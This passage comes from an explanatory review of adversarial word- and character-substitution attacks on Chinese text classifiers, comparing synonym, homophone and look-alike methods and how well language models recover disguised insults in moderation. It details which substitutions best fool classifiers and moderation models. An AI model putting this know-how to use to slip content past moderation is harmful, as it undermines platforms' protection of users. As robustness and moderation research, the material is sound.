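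OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, uses a stricter rule. It accepts a Chinese substitute only if it can have the same part of speech as the original word and one of its meanings has exactly the same sememes as one of the original's. This rules out "woman" for "man", and it can leave a word with no substitutes. The rule would still have accepted "father" for "man" in the version of HowNet that Liu and Li used.

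### Predicting words from the context

An attack can find replacement words with a masked language model instead of a dictionary. It hides a word and takes the model's most probable predictions for the gap as candidates. BAE does this in English with BERT, whose vocabulary includes many whole words. BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from BERT, but leaves the original word visible during prediction.

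The usual Chinese versions of BERT predict one character at a time. If an attack hides 糟糕 ("terrible") behind a single mask, it can only get one-character replacements. If it uses two masks, the model predicts each position separately, and the two best characters may not form a word.

TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language models, fills a two-character gap by choosing the most probable character for each position and joining the two, which can produce a pair that is not a word. Suppose that three words could fill the gap in "the screen's colour is very ...": 漂亮 ("pretty") with a probability of 0.4, and 鲜艳 ("vivid") and 明艳 ("bright") with 0.3 each (the numbers are invented). The most probable first character is 漂, at 0.4, and the most probable second character is 艳, at 0.6, because two of the words end in it. TextFlint's method would therefore produce 漂艳.

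Liu, Cai and Qi avoided the problem by using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model whose vocabulary contains Chinese words of several characters. The model can therefore fill a single mask with a whole word, much as in the sentence-piece model of Li and colleagues. In one review, the attack changed "apart from being a bit small, it seems to have no problems" to something like "apart from being a bit small, there's nothing wrong". The meaning hardly changed, but the classifier's label went from positive (86% confidence) to negative (51%).

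The same attack changed 没有Wi-Fi ("there is no Wi-Fi") in a hotel review to 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi"). The English translation printed with the altered review still reads "There is no WiFi", so a reader who relies on it will miss the change. The altered review still sounds negative because the guest also complains about the sockets, but the complaint about Wi-Fi is gone.

### How often the two methods succeed

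The table shows the results under the stop-word and repeat constraints alone, without the sentence-similarity check.

| | HowNet | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: attack success rate | 81.20% | 53.67% |
| Reviews: words changed | 32.54% | 40.33% |
| News: attack success rate | 74.94% | 75.40% |
| News: words changed | 37.35% | 40.88% |

On reviews, HowNet's lead of more than 27 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. On news, the two methods differ by about two texts out of some 450. HowNet replacements were therefore significantly more successful than the masked model's only on reviews, though Liu, Cai and Qi do not limit the claim to reviews in their introduction. Both methods also changed about a third of the words or more, which is a lot for attacks meant to leave a text reading as before.

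The masked model may do better on news than on reviews because the topic of a headline depends more on names and events, which a language model can easily replace with others of the same kind. In a negative review, the rest of the text usually makes the tone clear, so the model will often predict another negative word in place of the hidden one.

The attack in TextAttack's Chinese tutorial, which used the same two constraints, fits this explanation. Two of its five successes were described earlier, the headline about North Korea and the one in which an actress became a brand. In the third, a controversy over a "photo of Merkel in a headscarf" became one over a "sexy headscarf photo", and the label changed from international news to entertainment. The fourth replaced a Taiwan trade fair with an art fair, and the label changed from Hong Kong and Macau politics to culture. The fifth replaced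 the Lu Xun Literature Prize with "the final", and the label changed from culture to entertainment.

All five headlines lost a name or an event that identified their subject. A human reader might well choose the new label too for the sexy photo and the art fair. Some of the masked model's 75.40% on news therefore probably comes from texts whose correct label had changed. Liu, Cai and Qi do not report how many.

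### Do only distant synonyms work?

Liu, Cai and Qi explain HowNet's success by arguing that most models withstand common synonyms, so successful attacks often depend on distant and unconventional ones. They point out that HowNet had the highest success rate on reviews and the lowest ratings from human judges.

Their example replaces 糟糕 ("terrible") with 下乘 ("inferior"). 糟糕 is an everyday word, while 下乘 is literary and usually describes poor writing or art. The characters in 下乘 are common, but on their own they mean "below" and "ride", so a model that reads single characters has little to indicate a complaint. This one replacement changed the model's label to positive, even though the next clause of the review advises against buying the product.

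The second example fits less well. In a review with the phrase "a really disappointing purchase", the attack replaced 失望 ("disappointed") with 万念俱灰, an idiom for utter despair that literally means "all hopes have turned to ashes". The idiom is well known and makes the complaint stronger, though it is absurd in a product review. The model's label changed from negative (83%) to positive (56%). The review also praises the courier for fast delivery and a good attitude, and with 失望 gone, that praise may have been enough to change the label. If so, many other replacements would have worked too.

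The search also favours distant synonyms because it keeps whichever candidate disrupts the model most. If a common synonym and a rare one are both on the list, the rare one will tend to be chosen whenever the model handles it less well. Liu, Cai and Qi's explanation is plausible, but two published examples cannot show how often this happens. A proper test would compare the success rates of common and rare candidates for the same words, and they do not report one.

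### Same meaning, good fit, same label

These examples involve three properties of a replacement. It can mean the same as the original word, fit the sentence, and leave the correct label unchanged. Each property can hold without the other two.

A synonym is not always a suitable replacement. 吃 and 食 both mean "eat", but 食 is the everyday verb in Cantonese. Replacing 吃 with 食 in the Mandarin question 你吃饭了吗 ("Have you eaten?") mixes Mandarin and Cantonese. If the classifier has to distinguish Mandarin from Cantonese writing, a reader can no longer be sure which label is right.

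A replacement can also fit the sentence while changing both its meaning and its label. Liu, Cai and Qi attacked a headline about the Volvo China Open, a tournament. The masked model replaced "Open" with "Show", and the label changed from sports (100%) to entertainment (92%). The new headline reads naturally, but it is about a different event, and entertainment is a reasonable label for it.

A text can keep its label even when the replacement word is neither a synonym nor a good fit. In the news item about the death of the anime director Toyoo Ashida, the HowNet attack replaced 导演 ("director") with 领奏, the lead player in a musical ensemble. "Japanese anime lead player" makes little sense, but readers learn later in the item that Ashida directed *Fist of the North Star*, so they would still label it entertainment.

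An adversarial example only has to keep its correct label. HowNet provides words with similar meanings, and a masked language model predicts words that fit the context, but neither method checks whether a replacement changes the correct label.

### Searching several kinds of meaning at once

In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) combined three sources of candidate replacements and tested them in English and Chinese. The first imitates typing errors, which in Chinese means characters that look or sound alike. The second takes synonyms from WordNet or its Chinese counterpart. The third uses BERT to find characters with a similar meaning in a similar context.

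To build the third source for Chinese, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,178 tokens, mostly single characters. They ran the sentences through BERT, which turned each occurrence of a token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its context, for a total of 508,619 vectors. To find replacements for a character, the attack computes its vector in the sentence and finds the 700 nearest ones. Any character that accounts for more than five of these becomes a candidate.

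This separates the meanings of a character well. 美 can mean "beautiful" or be short for the United States. In a headline about American visas, its candidates include the characters for Britain, Japan, Russia and Germany. In a headline about a sad and beautiful love story, they include characters for "lonely", "wonderful" and "sad". But most of the candidates in each case are not synonyms. Replacing 美 with 英 (Britain) in the first headline would change an American visa officer into a British one.

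SemAttack also searches differently from the attacks of Liu, Cai and Qi. It is a white-box attack, so it can calculate how small shifts in the input vectors would change the victim's output. It looks for a shift e* that minimises

‖e*‖ + c × g(x′),

where ‖e*‖ is the size of the shift, g(x′) measures how far the altered text x′ is from getting the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. After each step, the attack replaces each shifted vector with that of the nearest allowed candidate or the original character. All positions change together, so the attack needs no ranking of words. In the black-box version, Wang and colleagues attack a stand-in model whose parameters they know and then try the resulting texts on the real victim.

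They tested the Chinese version on BERT models for two tasks. One model sorted news headlines into 14 categories with 81.8% accuracy. The other sorted descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat, a messaging app, into 11 categories with 89.1% accuracy. The table shows how often the attack produced any wrong label. HotFlip, an older attack included for comparison, can replace a word with any other in the vocabulary.

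| Source of candidates | Average number of candidates | News headlines: white-box / black-box | WeChat accounts: white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound or shape | 8.53 | 96.6 / 52.3% | 86.0 / 49.4% |
| Chinese WordNet | 0.27 | 15.6 / 8.4% | 32.8 / 19.5% |
| Context vectors | 17.06 | 95.0 / 55.9% | 96.8 / 51.8% |
| All three | – | 99.0 / 58.6% | 98.7 / 54.5% |
| HotFlip | Whole vocabulary | 81.4 / 44.3% | 95.2 / 21.7% |

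The white-box attack with all three sources changed about two characters per headline. Its success rate fell by more than 40 percentage points on both tasks when it had no access to the victim's parameters. These black-box success rates are lower than the roughly 75% that Liu, Cai and Qi achieved on news, but their attacks could query the victim after every change and make far more changes.

Chinese WordNet did worst because it provided barely one candidate for every four characters. In English, WordNet provided 2.38 candidates per word and reached a white-box success rate of 84.6% on Yelp reviews. The tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests that a dictionary attack transfers to a new language only if that language has an equally rich dictionary. HowNet, with 127,266 Chinese words, is a better starting point.

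The few successes with Chinese WordNet suggest that common synonyms, not only distant ones, can fool a Chinese classifier. In one, replacing 城市 with 都市, both ordinary words for "city", made the model label a property headline as technology news. In another, replacing 提高 with 提升, both common words for "raise", changed the label from financial to stock-market news. The low success rate does not show that common synonyms rarely work, since most characters had no synonym to try.

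Wang and colleagues found that sports headlines were the hardest to attack and horoscopes the easiest. The attack in TextAttack's tutorial also failed on all five sports headlines that the classifier had labelled correctly. Sports headlines often contain several clues to their topic, such as players, teams and competitions, so replacing one or two may not be enough to change the classifier's label.

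Wang and colleagues left TextFooler and BERT-Attack out of the Chinese comparison, arguing that Chinese lacked the tools these attacks need, such as part-of-speech checkers and stop-word filters. A year later, Liu, Cai and Qi ran attacks of the same type with Jieba, a stop-word list and a multilingual language model, though without a part-of-speech check.

To test whether altered headlines kept their labels, Wang and colleagues showed native speakers 50 original and 50 altered headlines and asked them to choose between the correct label and the wrong label targeted by the attack. The readers chose correctly 94.0% of the time on the originals and 93.7% on the altered headlines, which is good evidence that the attack rarely made its target label look right. But with only two options, readers could not choose a third label that suited the new text better. The test also would not detect a change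 of fact, such as when the attack replaced one character in a headline about whales having four legs 40 million years ago and changed the whales to carp.

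## Replacing characters by sound

Unlike a synonym, a homophone usually doesn't make sense in the sentence, so the attack depends on readers working out the intended word from its sound. Chinese readers get practice at this from pinyin typing errors. Typists may pick the wrong character for the right pinyin. They may also enter the wrong pinyin, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out, and Zhang and colleagues trace some of these errors to regional dialects.

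People also swap homophones on purpose. Online, they jokingly write 焦虑 ("anxiety") as 蕉绿 ("banana green") because both are pronounced jiāolǜ (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?*). *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines online reviews whose writers use such substitutions to criticise something while avoiding detection.

### Degrees of similarity

A Mandarin syllable has an optional opening consonant (the initial), the remaining sounds (the final) and a tone. In 摆 (bǎi, "put"), the initial is b, the final is ai and the tone is the third. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, count 21 initials, 39 finals and four tones. Thousands of characters share these few sounds, so dozens of characters can have the same syllable, such as shì.

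| Relation | What the two characters share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same syllable and tone | Initial, final and tone | 不 (bù, "not") and 部 (bù, "department") |
| Same syllable, different tone | Initial and final | 死 (sǐ, "die") and 四 (sì, "four") |
| Similar syllable | Some parts, with the others close in sound | 四 (sì, "four") and 是 (shì, "is") |

Researchers define "homophone" differently. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, call only the top row of the table perfect homophones and treat substitutions that change the tone as near-homophones. Liu, Cai and Qi compare pinyin without tones, so their homophone attack covers the top two rows. Two studies of homophones may therefore have tested substitutions of different difficulty.

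### Argot's pinyin rules and a random choice

Argot, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, replaces a whole word with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. It uses three rules to find the replacement. The word pairs in this table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Rule | Original word | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same pinyin | 公式 (gōngshì, "formula") | 攻势 (gōngshì, "offensive") |
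| Exchange an and ang, en and eng, or in and ing | 人民 (rénmín, "the people") | 人名 (rénmíng, "personal name") |
| Exchange z and zh, c and ch, or s and sh | 资源 (zīyuán, "resources") | 支援 (zhīyuán, "support") |

The two exchange rules imitate real confusions between sounds. Many Mandarin speakers, especially in southern China, do not consistently distinguish these sounds, which can lead to typing errors.

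Pinyin edits made up the largest share of changes in Argot's successful attacks, ahead of its four other kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of candidates the rules produce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later tested each kind of edit alone and found that pinyin and shape edits had the highest success rates.

Liu, Cai and Qi use a simpler method. Their attack lists the characters that have the same pinyin letters as the original and picks some at random, without favoring common characters or those with the same tone.

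Argot can replace a word with another real word, so a reader may take "offensive" at face value before realising that the writer meant "formula". The attack of Liu, Cai and Qi typically changes one character of a longer word. The result is often not a word, so readers can tell that something is wrong, and the unchanged character helps them guess the original.

### Success rates under the lighter constraints

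The homophone attack of Liu, Cai and Qi succeeded on 74.14% of reviews and 86.21% of news items when only the stop-word and repeat rules applied. On news, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than that of either HowNet or the masked language model, a difference too large to attribute to chance with about 450 texts. On reviews, its rate was seven points lower than HowNet's but 20 points higher than the masked model's.

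To achieve this, the attack altered 54.67% of the words in reviews and 49.63% in news items, compared with 32.54% and 37.35% for HowNet. The argument that readers are used to typing slips is convincing for one or two wrong characters, but few readers are used to a mistake in every second word. Even so, in a version of the attack with a further constraint, human judges rated the homophone texts as the most faithful to their original labels.

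The high success rate on news comes partly from place names. Liu, Cai and Qi report that attacks on labels tied to a region, such as mainland China politics, most often succeeded when they changed the name of a country or region. In one headline, Olympic champions have ended a visit to 澳, which can be short for Macau or Australia. The paper's English translation uses Australia, but the original label, Hong Kong and Macau politics, suggests Macau. After the attack replaced 澳 with a character of similar sound, the model labelled the headline as sports with 86% confidence. Readers can probably still work out the place name, but some might have labelled the headline as sports even before the change, because it is about Olympic champions.

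A homophone can also introduce a misleading meaning. In a comment on the spirit of the New Year, the attack replaced the first character of 应该 (yīnggāi, "should") with one that means "win", and the model's label changed from culture to sports. Liu, Cai and Qi attribute this change to the new character. A reader would easily recognize "win" as a mistake for "should", but the classifier treats it as evidence about the topic.

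### How "crash" became "four machine"

One of the attacked reviews complains that a phone crashes easily, is too quiet during calls and has few functions. The word for "crash" is 死机 (sǐjī), literally "dead machine". The attack changed it to 四机 (sìjī), "four machine", and the model's label went from negative with 95% confidence to positive with 84%.

死 and 四 share a syllable but differ in tone, so they are not perfect homophones. A reader can still easily recover the word, because "four machine" means nothing here, the preceding word 容易 ("prone to") suggests a fault, and 死机 is the obvious fault for a phone. Chinese speakers also closely associate the number four with death because the two words sound similar. This makes the example unusually easy, and a random draw will often produce a harder one.

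The replacement removed the character for "die", which was probably the model's strongest sign of a complaint. The other two complaints remained, but they consist of neutral words, such as "small" and "few", that are negative only when combined with "sound" and "functions". The original label clearly still applies, so this is a genuine adversarial example.

### Characters with several readings

Some characters have more than one pronunciation, depending on the word. Ji and colleagues give the example of 长, which is pronounced zhǎng in 生长 ("grow") and cháng in 长江 (the Yangtze River). An attack that looks up only the reading cháng might replace the 长 in 生长 with 常 (cháng). The result, 生常, does not sound like 生长, so readers can't recover the original word by sounding it out.

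The classifier may change its label anyway, which the software counts as a success. Liu, Cai and Qi call this a false success. They describe such cases as rare but give no number, so the effect on the reported success rates is unknown.

An attack can avoid most of these errors by looking up the pronunciation of the whole word, which it has already found by segmentation. This doesn't help when the character is a word by itself. For example, 还 means "still" when read hái and "return" when read huán, and only the rest of the sentence shows which is right. Cao and colleagues mention PGAS, a 2022 attack that deliberately replaces characters that have several readings.

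Large language models also have trouble identifying which of a character's readings applies in a given word. Ji and colleagues asked models which of two characters sounded like a given character in a given word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that they ran without step-by-step reasoning, was right 86.4% of the time when the wrong option matched none of the character's readings. When the wrong option matched another of the character's readings, as 常 does for the 长 in 生长, accuracy fell to 59.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

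### Is this still a word-level attack?

Liu, Cai and Qi present their method as word substitution and criticise earlier character-level attacks for replacing parts of words and making texts less fluent. But turning 死机 into 四机 also replaces part of a word. TextAttack's documentation is similarly ambiguous, calling the operation a "character swap" but describing it as replacing words with entries from a homophone dictionary.

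The search is word-level and the edit is character-level. Argot's pinyin rules work on whole words at both stages. Cao and colleagues classify WordHanding, a 2019 homophone attack, as word-level and PGAS as character-level, so readers can't learn much from these labels about how an attack changes the text.

The perturbation rate depends on whether it counts words or characters. Changing 死 alters one of the phone review's seven words but only one of its 12 characters, so the 54.67% of words altered in reviews is not comparable with Argot's rates, which count characters.

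### What the classifier loses

BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for 死 and 四 that don't encode pronunciation, so the model cannot use an unexpected character's pronunciation to work out the meaning the way a reader can.

Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by combining each word's usual representation with one for its pinyin. The average attack success rate fell only from 70.1% to 65.4%, possibly because the characters already contain nearly all the information needed to classify ordinary text, so a model can do well in training without relying much on the sound.

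A more radical solution would be to give the model only pinyin. Swapping perfect homophones would then leave the input unchanged, but the model would also lose the distinctions that characters provide. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compares language models trained on characters with models trained on pinyin with tone marks. The character model had a perplexity of 9.14, and the two pinyin models had 10.53 and 10.36. Lower perplexity means a model is less uncertain about the next piece of text. In a test of word choice, the pinyin models fell furthest behind the character model when the competing words overlapped in sound.

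### What large language models know about pronunciation

Large language models also receive text as numbered pieces that don't show how it is pronounced, but they learn a good deal about pronunciation from their training data. Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a character's initial, final and tone from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized Chinese model. The classifiers worked on characters they had not seen before and did much better than controls trained on shuffled labels, so the model had learned to represent sound.

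Using this knowledge is harder for models. In Ji and colleagues' main test, a model had to choose which of two characters sounded exactly like a third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above 90% whenever the wrong option had a different initial or final, but only 72.7% when only the tone differed. The basic Qwen2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, scored between 51% and 56% when only the tone differed, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

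Confusing tones may not matter much for recovering disguised words, because a reader who sees 四机 has to ignore the tone anyway to get to 死机. The model does need to recognise that the syllables match, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well.

Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tested recovery more directly in *Phun-Bench*. They automatically replaced the characters in common four-character idioms with homophones. For example, 人杰地灵, a phrase for a place that produces outstanding people, became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. Such strings are very unlikely to appear in training data, so a model cannot rely on having memorized the answer. Yue and colleagues tested whether each model could recover the idiom directly. They also separately tested the two steps of recovering it through pinyin, turning the altered characters into pinyin and finding the idiom from its pinyin.

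| Model | Characters to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Altered idiom to original, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 97.2% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 61.8% when it answered directly, but would be about 94% (0.996 × 0.946) if it took the two steps one after the other. It could usually give the characters' sound and identify the idiom with that sound, but it often failed to combine the two steps without help. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps often include pinyin. Reasoning more than tripled Qwen3-8B's score without changing the model's size.

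Three Chinese students took samples of the same test and got nearly everything right. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, was already close to them on this task. It did worse on puns within sentences, recovering the second meaning 81.3% of the time.

### Restoring internet homophones

Ma and colleagues collected 365 homophones that people use as wordplay on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba, and asked four models for the original words. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they also created four new variants of each homophone. For 蕉绿 (jiāolǜ), two variants kept the sound. One of these changed a single character, and the other, 浇律, changed both. The remaining two variants changed both characters and tones.

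| Model | Internet homophone | All characters new, same sound | Average of all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

The middle column is the clearest test of memorisation. 浇律 sounds exactly like 蕉绿, so a model that relied only on sound would do equally well on both. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by almost 32 percentage points, which suggests that it had already seen many of the popular homophones.

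Ma and colleagues also calculated a consistency ratio. For each internet homophone that a model restored correctly, they took the share of its four variants that the model also restored, then averaged these shares. A high ratio suggests reasoning from sound, and a low one suggests memorisation. They conclude that larger models mostly reason while smaller ones mostly remember. But the accuracies in the table cap the ratio. Even if every restored variant belonged to a homophone that the model had also restored, the ratio could not exceed 62% for DeepSeek-R1 (51.4 ÷ 83.3), 60% for o3-mini and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, so even the two stronger models failed on a large share of the variants of words they had restored.

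The comparison does not isolate the effect of size either, because the two stronger models are also the two reasoning models. Yue and colleagues separated size from reasoning by testing the whole Qwen3 family with and without reasoning, and found that both helped.

DeepSeek-R1 recovered 97.7% of Yue and colleagues' altered idioms, a far higher share than for these variants. The idioms are probably easier because four syllables usually fit only one idiom, while two syllables can fit several words. Many internet homophones also sound only roughly like the original.

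Models did worse on internet homophones when the substitute was a real word with its own meaning, which suggests that whole-word replacements like Argot's may be harder for them to undo than nonsense like 四机. They did worst when the substitute had fewer characters than the original, as when 酱紫 (jiàngzǐ) replaces 这样子 (zhèyàngzi, "like this"), imitating how it sounds when spoken quickly. The homophone attacks described here do not produce such contractions, so they leave out some of the hardest wordplay that people use.

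### Disguised insults in real posts

Guo and colleagues studied the problem in content moderation, where people disguise insults by replacing words with others that sound similar. Earlier tests had mostly used substitutions made by a program, but they collected 500 real comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Half were offensive, and the other half contained the same kinds of substitution in harmless jokes or typing errors, so a model could not succeed just by flagging odd spelling. Three native speakers labelled every comment.

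Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 classified each comment as offensive or not. The table shows four of them. Guo and colleagues also tested two of these four with other prompts. The F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that were offensive with the share of offensive comments that the model flagged.

| Model and prompt | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
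|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 157 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, given pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told to reason step by step | 149 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, given pinyin | 105 | 39 | 0.668 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 107 | 34 | 0.670 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 114 | 19 | 0.672 |

o3-mini was right 73.4% of the time, while a program that flagged every comment would be right only half the time. Comparing their scores makes the models look worse, because the best model score was 0.672 and such a program would get 0.667. The models mainly failed by missing disguised insults, and they rarely flagged harmless jokes. They had more trouble detecting replacements that used other Chinese characters, as the homophone attacks do, than those that used letters or digits.

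Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step made it miss more insults. Reasoning helps only if the model considers how the text sounds, and in one published case GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both reasoned about the literal text instead. They interpreted a disguised insult as a remark about a building and explained why it was harmless.

Guo and colleagues did not test undisguised versions of the comments, so their scores do not measure how much of the difficulty comes from the disguise. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

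### Does adding pinyin to the prompt help?

If models have learned how characters sound but do not use this information unprompted, giving them the pinyin might help. Studies have produced conflicting results. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) tested how well models detect offensive sentences in which characters have been replaced by homophones. Adding pinyin lowered every model's accuracy, and using pinyin alone also gave worse results than using the text.

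Guo and colleagues found the opposite with toneless pinyin. GPT-4o detected 16 more of the 250 offensive comments and Qwen2.5-32B detected 14 more, with only two or three more false alarms each. GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments, so Guo and colleagues overstate the result when they write that pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy. The studies used different texts and models, so it is unclear why their results differ.

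Pinyin did not help models restore internet homophones. Ma and colleagues first gave the models a sentence containing each homophone, which raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 89.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's to 29.3%. Adding pinyin did not change the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and it slightly lowered those of the two smaller models. In the idiom test, models could almost always find the answer from its pinyin, but those idioms had exactly the same pinyin as their altered versions. The pinyin of an internet homophone often differs from that of the original word, so a model still has to work out which sounds to change. Worked examples showing how a person reasons from the sound to the word raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 29.3% to 40.0%.

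## Replacing characters by shape

Papers on Chinese attacks mostly use "morphology" to mean the visible structure of characters, rather than the study of how meaningful parts combine into words, as in linguistics. Liu, Cai and Qi also use it to mean visible structure, and call characters that look similar "morphonyms".

In linguistics, the morphology of 彩票 ("lottery") is 彩, which here means "prize", followed by 票 ("ticket"). The visible structure of 彩, by contrast, is 采 on the left and three slanting strokes, 彡, on the right. The shape attack of Liu, Cai and Qi uses only visible structure. In a headline about the Korean lottery, it replaced 彩 with 踩 ("step on"), which also contains 采. The model's label changed from financial news (84% confidence) to culture (77%).

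### Three ways to change how a character looks

An attack can replace a character with a look-alike, split it into its components, or rebuild it from similar-looking signs in other scripts. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested look-alikes and splitting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested splitting and signs from other scripts.

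| Operation | Original | Altered | What a text model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | 介 ("between") | 价 ("price") | A different common character |
| Splitting | 精 ("refined") | 米青 ("rice", "green") | Two common characters |
| Signs from other scripts | 加 ("add") | カロ | Two Japanese letters, ka and ro |

Zhang and colleagues let Argot split a character only if its components stand side by side or one partly encloses the other, because these splits confuse readers least. For example, 否 ("no") has 不 ("not") above 口 ("mouth"), so 不口 would look like two separate words.

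Yang and colleagues also tested a change of shape that hardly reduces detection. They rewrote about 2,500 toxic comments in each of eight ways and asked nine language models whether the results were toxic. One way was to replace simplified characters with their traditional forms, such as 乐 ("happy") with 樂. The two forms look quite different, yet with instructions in Chinese, seven of the nine models detected more of the toxic comments after the change. Their training data probably contain plenty of text in both forms. A replacement character therefore causes errors when it rarely appeared in that context in the training data, not simply because it looks different.

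### How Argot finds a look-alike

Argot splits a character into its components with an open-source tool. It then tries every way of replacing one component with another from a full list, deleting one, or adding one. Most of the results are not real characters, and Argot discards those.

For example, 很 ("very") consists of 彳 and 艮. Replacing 彳 can give 狠 ("ruthless"), 恨 ("hate") or 根 ("root"), and deleting it leaves the rare character 艮. Argot chooses among such candidates by comparing pictures of them with a picture of the original.

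The comparison uses a Siamese network, which is two image networks with the same parameters. Each turns the picture of one character into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists gives a similarity score. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 16,008 pairs of similar characters from an open-source collection. Argot takes the candidate with the highest score. In a review that begins "very good", it replaced 很 with 狠, and a character-based CNN's label for the review changed from positive to negative.

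Liu, Cai and Qi use a simpler method, choosing candidates at random from the characters that share a component with the original. Characters that share a component don't always look very similar. For example, 彩 and 踩 share 采, but it is on the left of 彩 and the right of 踩, so few readers would confuse the two at a glance. Argot's single best match should be easier to read, but it gives the attack only one look-alike to try for each character.

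Both methods depend on components, so they are likely to miss pairs such as 人 ("person") and 入 ("enter"). The two characters look almost the same, but each has only two strokes and no components to exchange.

### Why shape often does worse than sound

When only the stop-word and repeat rules applied, the shape attack of Liu, Cai and Qi succeeded on 43.21% of reviews and 60.23% of news items. These were the lowest rates among their four sources of replacements, well below the homophone attack's 74.14% and 86.21%. The shape attack's edits were no lighter, at about 46% of the words on each task.

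Some of the attack's successes may also depend partly on sound. The published examples contain six different shape swaps, and three of them keep both the syllable and the tone. 彩 and 踩 are both pronounced cǎi. In a headline urging people to practise thrift, the attack replaced 厉 with 历 (both lì) and 俭 with 捡 (both jiǎn), and the label changed from mainland China politics to culture. Argot's swap of 很 for 狠 also keeps the sound, hěn. Readers can recover such words from their sound as well as their shape, and a homophone attack could have made the same swaps.

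The change from 介绍 (jièshào, "introduce") to 价绍 (jiàshào) relies more on shape. 价 is 介 with the component 亻 added on the left, so the original character is still visible and a reader will hardly stumble over it. But the swap probably has little effect on a classifier. 绍 seldom appears outside 介绍 and proper names, so it strongly suggests the missing 介. "Introduce" also expresses no opinion, so hiding it removes no evidence of the reviewer's sentiment.

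The classification of the review that contains 价绍 changed from positive (97%) to negative (61%), but the attack had also turned 不用 ("no need to") into 否用. Since 否 can mean "deny", this second substitution probably caused most of the shift.

One possible reason sound does better than shape is that it offers more replacements. Only a handful of common characters contain 介, while dozens have the syllable jie in some tone, and a search with more options is more likely to find one that changes the label. Liu, Cai and Qi do not report how many candidates each method produced. The weakness of 价绍 does not explain the difference, because a homophone such as 借 (jiè, "borrow") would also have left 绍 in place.

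Results from Argot fit this explanation. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues limited Argot to one kind of edit against a character-based CNN, shape edits succeeded 80.1% of the time and sound edits 70.1%, the reverse of what Liu, Cai and Qi found. Argot's sound edits replace a whole word with another real word, which leaves fewer options than replacing any single character. But the CNN was also an older kind of network, so the supply of replacements may not be the only reason for the reversal.

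The test by Yang and colleagues suggests that supply is not the full explanation. Each method produced one version of a comment, without searching for the most damaging replacement, and changed between 27% and 29% of the characters on average. Homophones still did more damage than look-alikes or splitting on all nine models. The table shows the share of toxic comments that four of the models detected when given instructions in Chinese.

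| Model | Original | Look-alikes | Splitting | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.78% | 67.68% | 67.31% | 48.56% |
| GPT-4o | 81.29% | 66.51% | 74.20% | 48.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.05% | 59.59% | 56.00% | 38.95% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.63% | 85.86% | 83.04% | 68.10% |

Homophones were also easier for people to read. On a scale from 1 to 5, four annotators gave them an average of 4.2 for readability, compared with 3.7 for look-alikes and 3.5 for splitting. Yang and colleagues discarded sentences that scored below 3, so the averages overstate readability for all three methods.

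Another possible reason is that look-alikes keep some of the meaning. Characters with the same radical often relate to the same subject, such as water or illness, and tend to occur in similar texts. If a swap keeps the radical, the model may treat the new character much like the old one. Homophones usually have nothing in common except their sound. None of these studies tested this idea, which would require comparing swaps that keep the radical with swaps that change it.

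Giving a classifier information about the shape of characters has so far made attacks only slightly less successful. When Zhang and colleagues added features taken from the appearance of characters to the classifier's input, the success rate of shape edits fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. Argot's five edits together succeeded 76.99% of the time against ChineseBERT, a language model trained with both sound and shape features, and 81.47% of the time against the standard Chinese BERT.

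### A code for sound and shape together

Argot chooses each replacement for either its sound or its shape. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, looked for characters that resemble the original in both sound and shape. They described each character with an existing 11-position code, developed for correcting Chinese spelling.

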